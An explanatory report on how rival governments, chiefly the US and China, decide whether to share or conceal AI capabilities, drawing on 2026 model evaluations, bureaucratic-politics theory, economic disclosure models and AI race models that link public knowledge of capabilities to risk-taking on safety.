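# How rival governments decide whether to share or conceal AI capabilities

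## What governments can disclose or conceal, and who decides

A government that owns or oversees advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide what to tell other governments, companies and its own citizens about what that AI can do. Britain and the United States made one such decision on July 23, 2026, when their AI testing bodies, the UK Artificial Intelligence Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published test results for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week before. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. The report was public, so officials in Beijing could also learn from it how far American models get when testers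 switch off their safeguards.

A capability is what an AI system or a weapon can do, not how its makers built it. Disclosure is deliberately giving others information about a capability, and governments can do it to varying degrees.

### What there is to share or withhold

At a minimum, a government can disclose that a capability exists. When the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, warned in December 2026 that AI companies had found weaknesses in current encryption, it did not describe the weaknesses, and an official would not name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

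A government can go further and disclose how strong the capability is. The Kimi K3 tests included ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. These scores show how far apart the models are but not why.

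A government can reveal what a capability does while concealing how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States in the 1980s apparently let Soviet intelligence learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false details about the method.

Governments can also grant or restrict access, meaning permission to use a model. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Those customers could use the model but did not get its weights, the numbers produced by training that define it.

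A model's weights are the most a developer can hand over short of teaching others to build the model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Chinese companies often release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 this way within days of the British and American tests. Publishing weights combines several kinds of disclosure, since it also reveals that the model exists, gives everyone access to it and lets anyone measure its capabilities. The training data and methods can still stay secret.

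A government can publish some of its rules for judging a capability and keep others secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that for decades American export rules publicly specified the encryption key length at which a product became subject to control, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposes the same for AI, with a public threshold for review and secret tests.

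### Why telling one audience tells the others

The possible listeners are rivals, allies, the public and companies, and it is hard to talk to just one of them.

Banks and hospitals cannot fix a weakness that nobody tells them about, but a public warning that reaches all of them will also reach foreign intelligence services. Companies are a narrower audience, but they have foreign customers and staff, and spies can enter their networks. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that American intelligence officials worried that China might steal the AI labs' encryption work, and notes that the labs are responsible for their own security. Allies have their own secrets to protect, but they also have leaks and their own reasons to publish.

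A government that conceals information from a rival usually has to conceal it from its own voters too. In August 2026 the White House told Semafor that it did not plan to publish the details of its framework for testing frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time). Safety advocates objected that nobody approves medicines or cars by secret methods. Semafor's columnist thought this objection somewhat missed the point. He argued that the science of testing is so immature that there is little to hide yet, and that the government gains an early look at new tools for cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

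One statement can also serve different purposes for different audiences. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". The announcement was a sales pitch to foreign buyers, a claim of success to American voters, and a signal to Beijing, meaning an action intended to change what a rival believes. Rivals should discount signals that a weaker state could send just as easily, such as boasts. The 19 sets of benchmark results behind the announcement were harder to fake, since anyone could rerun the public ones.

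### What is different about AI

Governments have long had secret weapons, but they mostly ordered and paid for them. Private companies build frontier AI with their own investors' money. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that private AI investment in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and that the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's whole budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. So a government often learns what an AI system can do by asking its maker. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. The developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see the full danger.

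The same model can serve civilian and military purposes. Pruet and colleagues observe that models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. A company that releases a better programming assistant may also be releasing a better hacking tool, and it cannot advertise the programming skill without strongly hinting at the hacking skill.

AI models are also easier to copy than weapons such as bombers. A government whose spies copy a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas one whose spies photograph a bomber still has to build the plane.

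The owner of an AI model may not know how capable it is. Political scientists use the term private information for what one side knows about its own strength or intentions and the other side does not. A missile's builder generally has that information, but an AI model's strength shows only in testing, and the results depend on how hard the testers push. Pruet and colleagues note that models can do many tasks with a lot of computing power that they fail with a little. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, so a tester who ran it once would most likely have concluded that it couldn't. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro model as roughly level with the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's private tests put it closer to the older GPT-5. DeepSeek may have exaggerated, or both may have reported honestly on different tests.

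The state of the race is therefore disputed. American companies led in late 2026, and most estimates put Chinese companies several months behind. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and attributed it partly to American chip restrictions.

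China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in scores in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This can be consistent with estimates that put the gap in months, because a small difference in score can take months to close. But the sources conflict on how the gap is changing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's spring chart, which shows the gap widening, with the independent Artificial Analysis index, which shows it holding steady. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state and CAISI to the American one, so neither is a neutral source.

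### Who decides

In the United States at least five bodies have a hand in the choice:

- The NSA belongs to the Defense Department. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, its director decides which models are strong enough at cyberattack to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test.
- CAISI is a civilian office inside the Commerce Department. It tests models before and after release and publishes some of what it finds, above all about Chinese models.
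- The Commerce Department itself runs export controls, the legal restrictions on passing goods, software or technology to foreigners. It used one in June 2026 against Anthropic, which then withdrew its most advanced models.
- White House staff, among them the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinate the agencies and sometimes deal with companies directly, as they did over GPT-5.6.
- The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in autumn 2026 under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI risks. Its reported charter, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, includes the question of whether the law should oblige labs to tell the government about security breaches.

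In June, Gold found that AI companies were unsure which agency was in charge, because the request to OpenAI had come from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department.

China spreads the work over several ministries too:

- The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, and so has a say in what technology Chinese firms may pass abroad.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology steers the state's research programmes.
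- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, writes the economic plans, including those for computing power and the use of AI in industry.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has since 2023 reviewed generative AI services before companies offer them to the Chinese public.

All of them answer to the Communist Party leadership, whose internal arguments seldom reach outsiders.

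### Three explanations of the same choice

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the American political scientist Graham Allison asked why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and why the United States answered with a blockade. He thought the answer depended on what one assumes a government is, and he analyzed the crisis three times, each under a different assumption.

One can treat the government as a single person who picks the option that best serves their aims. Officials like to describe themselves this way. In a 2016 speech that Green and Long quote, Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

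One can also treat a government as a collection of organisations that do what they have practised. Soviet crews in Cuba left the missile sites uncamouflaged, visible to American spy planes, although the operation depended on secrecy. Allison argued that they built the sites as they did at home, where nobody bothered with camouflage. Routine can also produce too much secrecy. Green and Long describe how the Pentagon restricts knowledge of sensitive programmes to short lists of people, so that even in classified war games many players have to take a weapon on trust. One American wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Officials who have never heard of a capability cannot propose disclosing it.

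Allison's remaining assumption is that a government is a set of officials who have different jobs and rivals and who bargain with each other. The result may be something none of them wanted.

All three fit an episode from June 2026, when administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the new executive order into effect. The state's interest would be in withholding test results that can help attackers and foreign governments. Routine would also favor secrecy, because the order had moved the central role to the NSA, which normally works in secret, whereas a civilian office like CAISI had been free to share. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the bargaining. It names Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as the winners, and reports that other officials were upset at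 Cairncross's growing influence and that OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve CAISI's power. By July 8 CAISI was publishing again, and its two reports that month were both about Chinese models. That looks like the state's interest at work, though it would also suit officials who had settled on a compromise.

Pressure from outside the government also affects the bargaining. Industry's effect is fairly easy to see in the executive order. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer passed it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the order that Trump signed allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final limit probably reflects industry pressure as well as any estimate of how long testing takes. The effect of elections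 is harder to trace. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that anger over data centres was shaking up the midterm races while the president put outpacing China ahead of public worries about AI. A government in that position has a reason to play up its lead and some reason to play down the dangers, whatever its testers find.

### Institutional failure, bad luck and the prisoner's dilemma

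An institutional failure occurs when a government chooses an option that, given its own aims and what it knew at the time, was worse than another it could have taken. A policy is not a failure just because critics dislike it or because it turned out badly. The better option must also have been one that officials had the power and time to take.

A sound decision that turns out badly through bad luck is not a failure. Suppose a government shares a test result with an ally, with good grounds for putting the chance of a leak at one in a hundred, and the result leaks. A bargain between officials is not necessarily a failure either, since the number they settle on, such as thirty days, may be a good one.

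The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, is easier to mistake for failure because each side chooses well for itself and both end up worse off than they could have been. For example, the United States and China might each use their own AI to find flaws that leave both countries' power grids open to attack, and each could share or conceal what it found. In the table, the first number is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

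| | Beijing shares | Beijing conceals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Washington conceals | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Beijing shares, Washington gets 4 by concealing and 3 by sharing, because concealing lets it repair its own grid and keep a way into Beijing's. If Beijing conceals, Washington gets 1 by concealing and 0 by sharing. Beijing's payoffs are the same, so both conceal and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both shared. Reforming the NSA or the White House would not help here, because neither government has made a mistake. An agreement that each side could check would help, as would anything else that changes the payoffs.

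The diagnosis depends on the numbers, though. If a secret way into a rival's grid is worth less than it looks, because using it invites retaliation, the 4s might become 2s. Washington's best reply to sharing would then be to share (3 against 2), while its best reply to concealment would still be to conceal. Mutual sharing would be stable if the two governments reached it. A government that kept concealing out of habit, despite good evidence that the other side was ready to share, would be acting against its own interests.

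## Models of when a state reveals a secret capability

In the power-grid example, Washington and Beijing both knew every number in the table. Real rivals have to guess at each other's strength, and wrong guesses sometimes lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two governments that both fear the losses of a war would still fight one. Much of the later work on when to reveal a secret weapon starts from his answer.

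### Why rivals misjudge each other

The political scientist James Fearon imagines two states bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with the winner taking everything. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

In general, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cause A and B losses worth shares a and b of the prize. Both sides would then rather accept any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b than fight. Such deals exist whenever war causes any losses, provided that leaders don't enjoy gambling and the two sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold, so the puzzle is why governments fail to reach these deals.

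One reason is that the two sides disagree about p. If each side is sure it will win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both $80. Even if each side puts its own chances at only 70 percent, each values fighting at $50, and an even split is the only one both would accept.

Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from private information. They could resolve it by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and revealing its real strength may help the other side prepare for it.

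Japan had the second problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the Far East, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. Russian leaders didn't know about the improvement, so they refused compromises that Japan would have accepted. They would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

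Fearon thought that hiding strength could help explain such disagreements, but wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theory. Economists had already developed much of what was needed while studying what sellers tell buyers.

### How silence gives a state away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a seller who can prove his claims for free will end up telling the buyer everything, a result called unravelling. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, works through the steps for a manager selling a firm. The same steps apply to a state that wants its rival to think it is strong.

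Suppose a state's strength is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the state knows the number. It can prove the number to its rival or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

1. If every state stays silent, the rival rates each of them at the average, 1/2.
2. Any state stronger than 1/2 now gains by proving its strength, so it does.
3. The rival works out that the states still silent lie between 0 and 1/2, and rates them at 1/4.
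4. States between 1/4 and 1/2 now gain by revealing, which drops the rating of silence to 1/8, and so on.

The process stops only when a state at the threshold t does equally well by revealing or staying silent. It gets t by revealing and t/2, the average strength of the silent states, by staying silent. These are equal only when t = 0, so every state reveals its strength, except perhaps a state with none.

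Milgrom's own proof, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), doesn't assume that all strengths are equally likely. A salesman can always disclose everything he knows, so he will be vague only if vagueness makes the buyer think at least as well of the product as the whole truth would. The buyer's estimates therefore never fall below the truth. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so the estimates can't rise above the truth either, and vagueness gains the salesman nothing. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". If the salesman claims that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it barely exceeds it. By the same logic, a government that says an AI system can do "at least" some task gives its rival reason to assume that the system can do little more.

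The result depends on strong assumptions. Jiang lists two, that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience knows the other side has the information. Milgrom notes a third in his own model, that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Relaxing any of these assumptions lets some states stay silent.

### What a cost of revealing does

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, thinking of a firm whose announcements also inform its competitors. For a state, the cost might be that proving a capability exposes an intelligence source or lets foreign satellites identify a test site.

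Call this cost c. A state of strength s that reveals ends up with s − c, and a silent state still gets the average of the silent states. At the threshold the two are equal:

t − c = t/2, so t/2 = c and t = 2c.

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. States above 0.4 reveal, and states below it stay silent and get a rating of 0.2. A state at exactly 0.4 gets 0.2 either way, which confirms the threshold. A state at 0.35 would get only 0.15 by revealing, so it stays silent even though 0.2 underrates it. A state at 0.05 benefits from silence because it gets the same rating as stronger silent states.

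The threshold rises with the cost c and reaches 1 when c reaches 0.5, so at that cost or above no state reveals its capability. Verrecchia's original model uses a bell-shaped distribution of values instead of equally likely ones, but Jiang shows that a higher cost reduces disclosure there too.

A fixed cost is a poor description of what usually worries a defence ministry, though. The ministry worries that the rival will respond with a countermeasure, and the stronger the weapon, the more there is to lose. So suppose instead that revealing lets the rival destroy a share k of the state's strength. A state that reveals is left with (1 − k)s. At the threshold,

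(1 − k)t = t/2, so t(1/2 − k) = 0.

Unless k is exactly 1/2, the equation's only solution is t = 0, which again suggests full disclosure. But the equation finds only the cases where some state is indifferent, so it misses the case where every state strictly prefers silence.

Suppose all states are silent and the rival rates each of them at 1/2. The strongest possible state, with s = 1, has the most to gain by revealing, which would leave it with 1 − k. If k is less than 1/2, that state reveals and the silence breaks down. If k is more than 1/2, it does better by staying silent, as does every weaker state. Concealment by all is then an equilibrium, meaning that no state can do better by changing only its own choice.

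Following the rounds gives the same condition. If every state below some level t stays silent, the rival rates each of them at t/2. A state then prefers silence if (1 − k)s < t/2, or s < t/(2(1 − k)). Each round multiplies t by 1/(2(1 − k)).

| Share destroyed, k | Silent group multiplied each round by | Where it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | all reveal |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | all reveal |
| 0.5 | 1 | stays wherever it starts |
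| 0.6 | 1.25 | all conceal |
| 0.75 | 2 | all conceal |

When k is above 1/2, everyone revealing is still an equilibrium, because if the rival takes any silence as proof of zero strength, a state does better with a weakened reputation than with none. But this equilibrium is fragile, because unravelling now runs in reverse. With k = 0.6, if the weakest tenth of states stay silent, the next weakest do better by staying silent too, and so on until no state reveals. General concealment is more stable, so rivals that start out secretive can stay that way.

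With k = 0.6, the states are better off stuck in silence. The strongest gets 0.5 when all stay silent and would get 0.4 if all revealed, and weaker states gain even more from silence. The model leaves out the war that Fearon worried about, in which a rival that rates a state at 0.5 when its real strength is 0.9 may push it too far. Whether the silence is an institutional failure depends on how much weight the government gives to that danger.

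The possibility of war also makes secrecy more attractive, because a silent state keeps its full strength if war comes. If the chance of war is w, a silent state expects (1 − w) times its rating plus w times its true strength, and the critical value of k falls from 1/2 to (1 − w)/2. With a one-in-five chance of war, it becomes stable for all states to conceal once countermeasures would destroy 40 percent of what a state reveals.

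### When a state cannot prove its claims

These results assume that a state can show its strength convincingly. Fearon also considers a case where it can only talk. State B announces how far it is willing and able to fight, and then state A decides how much to demand. If A demanded less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, whether strong or weak. A would learn nothing from it, so A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change.

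In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Berlin discounted Russia's warnings, which turned out to be true.

A signal is informative only if it carries a burden or risk that a weaker or less determined state would not want to accept. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, and making public promises that voters will punish a leader for breaking. These signals don't remove the danger of war, and some increase it, because mobilising an army is convincing precisely when it makes war more likely.

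A state may also fail to convince because its rival is unsure whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their firms' earnings. In one of his explanations, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, so they can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

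Let p now be the chance that a state does not know its own strength and therefore has nothing to prove. The rival rates a silent state at a mixture of two averages, 1/2 for those that don't know and t/2 for those that know and are hiding. With all strengths equally likely, the threshold works out as

t = √p / (1 + √p).

If the probability p that a state doesn't know its own strength is 1/4, the threshold t below which informed states stay silent is 1/3. A quarter of all states are silent because they don't know their strength, which averages 1/2. Another quarter (a third of the three quarters that do know) are silent by choice, and their strength averages 1/6. The average strength of all silent states is therefore 1/3, which equals the threshold. Even if the rival thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the state doesn't know its strength, the weakest 9 percent of informed states can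 still stay silent.

Silence protects a state when its rival is unsure whether the state's government knows how strong it is. In Dye's model, an uninformed manager's firm is still of average value. If the rival instead suspects that a silent state has no weapon, it rates silent states lower, and states with a weapon have more reason to show it.

### Green and Long's theory

The formulas take the share k as given. Green and Long (2020) explain in *Conceal or Reveal?* when a government should expect k to be large or small. They study clandestine capabilities, which depend on secrecy to work. A new tank still fires after the enemy has seen it, but a way of jamming an enemy's missiles may stop working once the enemy finds and fixes the weakness.

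Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to signal secret capabilities. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for example, held that the value of a new military technology lay in using it to the greatest effect in wartime. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that this view needs qualifying for long peacetime competitions, where an advantage unknown to the rival brings no political gains. Whether signalling is worthwhile then depends on two variables.

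A state is more willing to reveal a secret capability that isn't unique, because if a rival develops a countermeasure, the state can still achieve the same thing some other way. It is also more likely to reveal a capability when it doubts that the rival can or will develop a countermeasure.

Both can be read as factors in k. Suppose the rival would neutralise 80 percent of a revealed capability. That alone would favour concealment, but if the owner could make up half of the loss, k would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which favours revealing. Both numbers are guesses about the future, and officials who run a secret programme may be inclined to overestimate the loss.

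Green and Long give one example of concealment and one of disclosure. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING, designed to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The programme was valuable, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, however, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were too resistant to change to overhaul their communications quickly. Green and Long say their main evidence, a long study of how the United States tracked Soviet submarines, supports both predictions.

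In *Article Review 145*, James Holmes (2020), a professor at the US Naval War College, finds the argument compelling but objects to the choice in its title. He points out that a navy can do both, by showing that it can hit ships from a great distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. He also notes a military drawback of secrecy that the theory leaves out. Crews can't practise realistically with a weapon that nobody may see, so it may perform badly when it is used.

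Holmes adds that the audience may be impressed by the wrong things. The strategist Edward Luttwak observed that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck, where they looked formidable, while American ships hid better missiles inside their hulls. The Soviet navy could therefore look stronger with the weaker fleet. In the disclosure models, a proof reveals strength exactly, but here what observers could see misled them.

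David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised a different objection in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange of letters with Green and Long in the journal *International Security*. They were concerned with technological diffusion, the risk that disclosure helps a technology spread. A countermeasure only takes away the owner's advantage, but a rival that copies the technology also gains a weapon, and so might governments outside the competition.

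Green and Long replied in the same exchange. Their theory can accommodate part of the objection by treating copying as another way for a rival to respond. If only relative strength counts, a rival that copies a share d of the revealed strength does as much harm as one that destroys that share, and concealment becomes stable when k + d is more than 1/2. Concealment is therefore stable when k = 0.3 and d = 0.3, although neither alone would stop a state from revealing. Third countries are harder to include, because a two-player model leaves out any government that learns from a public demonstration and causes trouble ten years later.

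### Revealing in a crisis

Green and Long write about years of peacetime rivalry, whereas Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu write about crises. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, they argue that the historical record is a poor guide because most states conceal or exaggerate their power. They therefore built a formal model.

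In the model, an aggressor state and a defender state compete over a long period, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither knows the other's full strength or willingness to fight, so each estimates the balance of power. War is a costly gamble, as in Fearon's work. Revealing a secret weapon changes the rival's estimate and therefore what the rival will risk. The study finds three situations in which revealing the weapon benefits the state that has it.

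**Revealing to substitute.** When a state is much stronger than its rival realises, showing the weapon corrects the rival's estimate and replaces a more direct show of force. Suppose A and B are dividing Fearon's $100, and A would win a war 80 percent of the time, but B believes the odds are even. Fighting would cost B $20, so B values it at $30 and won't accept less, which means A can get at most $70 peacefully. Once B has seen the weapon, it values fighting at 0.2 × 100 − 20 = $0, and A can hold out for nearly everything.

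**Revealing to reduce risk.** In this scenario, the two sides are about equally strong, but one is taking big risks. Jensen and colleagues draw on prospect theory, the finding in psychology that people take bigger risks when they see themselves as losing. In their example, China quarantines Taiwan because its leaders feel they are losing ground at home, and the United States responds by demonstrating a hidden technology instead of sending more aircraft carriers. The demonstration is meant to remind Beijing of what it stands to lose and give both sides time to negotiate.

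A state may reveal a secret capability to compensate when a war elsewhere has made it look weak. The study's example is Russia, whose performance in Ukraine lowered other governments' opinion of its army. Russia therefore has more reason than the United States to show off new weapons. Conversely, if Beijing concludes from fighting in the Middle East that American defences are poor, it has little reason to reveal its own capabilities and can keep modernising in private.

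The substitution case is the most convincing, since it requires only a rival that can correct its own mistakes. The risk-reduction case requires more, because a demonstration changes what a leader believes about the odds, but a leader who finds the status quo unbearable may gamble even at worse odds. The study partly recognises this difficulty and calls for much better intelligence on foreign leaders. The rival must also notice the demonstration and interpret it correctly, which, according to the study, takes diplomacy and planning that the US government currently lacks.

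On the older view, a crisis is the worst time to reveal a secret capability, because the government may need it within days. Jensen and colleagues think a crisis can be the time when revealing it does the most good. One way to decide between these views is to ask how long the rival would need to respond. A rival that needs five years to counter a new aircraft can do almost nothing about it during a five-week crisis, so k is small. But if the secret is a weakness in the rival's computer networks, the rival may be able to fix it before the crisis ends.

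### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

Most disclosure models assume that the owner of a capability knows how strong it is. With AI the owner often doesn't, so Dye's version, which allows for this, fits better than the basic one. Dye's version also suggests that testing changes how rivals interpret silence. Since American officials have publicly reported dozens of evaluations, Beijing can assume that Washington has a fair idea of what American models can do. Beijing may therefore infer more from American silence than Washington can from Chinese silence.

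Test results are also imprecise. According to Richardson (2001), Verrecchia later showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* that, when disclosure has a fixed cost, the threshold for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding good information does more damage. Unreliable benchmarks should therefore make governments disclose less, even those with little to hide.

The models also represent strength as one number, whereas an AI model has scores on hundreds of tests. Milgrom comes closest to this in a variation where the salesman has many pieces of data and the buyer can absorb only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. An official reading a developer's table of benchmarks should probably make the same assumption. This is hard to do because the official may not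 know which other tests the developer ran, and a publicly released AI model doesn't show what its maker has kept back.

AI differs most from the weapons Green and Long studied in how easily rivals can counter it, because k can vary widely within a single system. If an AI model finds an unknown flaw in a rival's software, revealing the flaw lets the rival repair it, so k for that flaw is close to 1 and Green and Long's logic favours secrecy. The general ability to find flaws is much harder to counter, since the rival would have to fix all its software. A government could therefore reveal the ability but hide the specific flaws, much as the NSA warned about encryption without describing the weaknesses. But a rival that believes the warning will start looking for flaws, and may find the same ones if it has capable AI of its own.

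Copying also matters more for AI than for the submarine tracking that Green and Long examined, because once a model's weights are public, d is close to 1 for any country with enough chips. Allison and Herzog's objection is therefore stronger for AI.

The threshold examples treat strength as fixed, so a secret keeps its value until somebody reveals it. But if China is about eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in April 2026, an American secret about what AI can do may last about eight months before Chinese labs can find out for themselves. That weakens the case for concealment, unless a demonstration would help the rival catch up sooner. Disclosed scores go out of date just as quickly, so a government that wants to be taken seriously has to keep disclosing new ones.

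Sometimes a company, rather than the government, decides whether to reveal a capability. The economists' models were about firms, and they describe AI companies fairly well. A company wants customers and investors to rate it highly, and silence makes them suspicious, so it publishes its scores. The countermeasures and copying that follow may do its government considerable harm, but the company doesn't count that harm when it decides. It can therefore reveal a capability that the state would have kept secret. Governments can restrict what companies release, though rivals can infer from a restriction that there is something worth restricting.

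Rival states may go to war even when they know each other's strength. Fearon's other main cause of war is a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Its rival may prefer to fight now, even though both agree on who is stronger today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets there, and that the commitment problem contributes more than private information does. If that's right, proof of rapid progress could frighten a rival into attacking. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. With AI, that could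 mean going well beyond publishing test scores and sharing access or computing power.

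## Models of what rivals do when they know each other's AI strength

A rival that learns of a new capability may make concessions, look for a countermeasure or go to war. If the capability is in AI, the rival may also speed up its own AI work and skip safety checks, which can endanger both countries.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the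 winner's own safety level, so the losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two states, with enmity at 1 and µ at 2. If neither state knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a state's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1 percent risk of disaster to the half of races that the state would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither state has a reason to cut safety.

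If each state knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A state with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75 and has a 75 percent chance of winning. If it cut its safety level to 0.74, its chance of winning would rise to 76 percent, but the higher risk of disaster would again cancel the gain.

If both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 1, the state that is behind loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, so the leader's safety can be no greater than its lead. The table shows the risk of disaster when the leader's capability is 1.5.

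| Rival's capability | Gap | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 25% | 20% |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 25% | 90% |

If rivals know each other's AI strength, the race is slightly safer when the gap between them is wide and far more dangerous when they are nearly tied. Averaged over all possible pairs of states, the risk is zero when neither state knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both.

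A state that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner can be reckless only if both states are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong states will also take big risks if their capabilities are close. This difference grows as µ rises. When µ is 4, the average risk falls to 8 percent if capabilities are private but only to 23 percent if they are public.

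Public knowledge sometimes lowers the risk, though. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the average risk is 56 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public. Halving enmity doubles the safety a leader can maintain with the same lead, but it has much less effect on a state that cannot see its lead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret otherwise.

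### When the leader can lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology, such as an AI system or a biological weapon. As before, each has a capability x, chooses a safety level s and gets a performance of k = x − s. The payoffs are also the same. But state 1 now wins with probability

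e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

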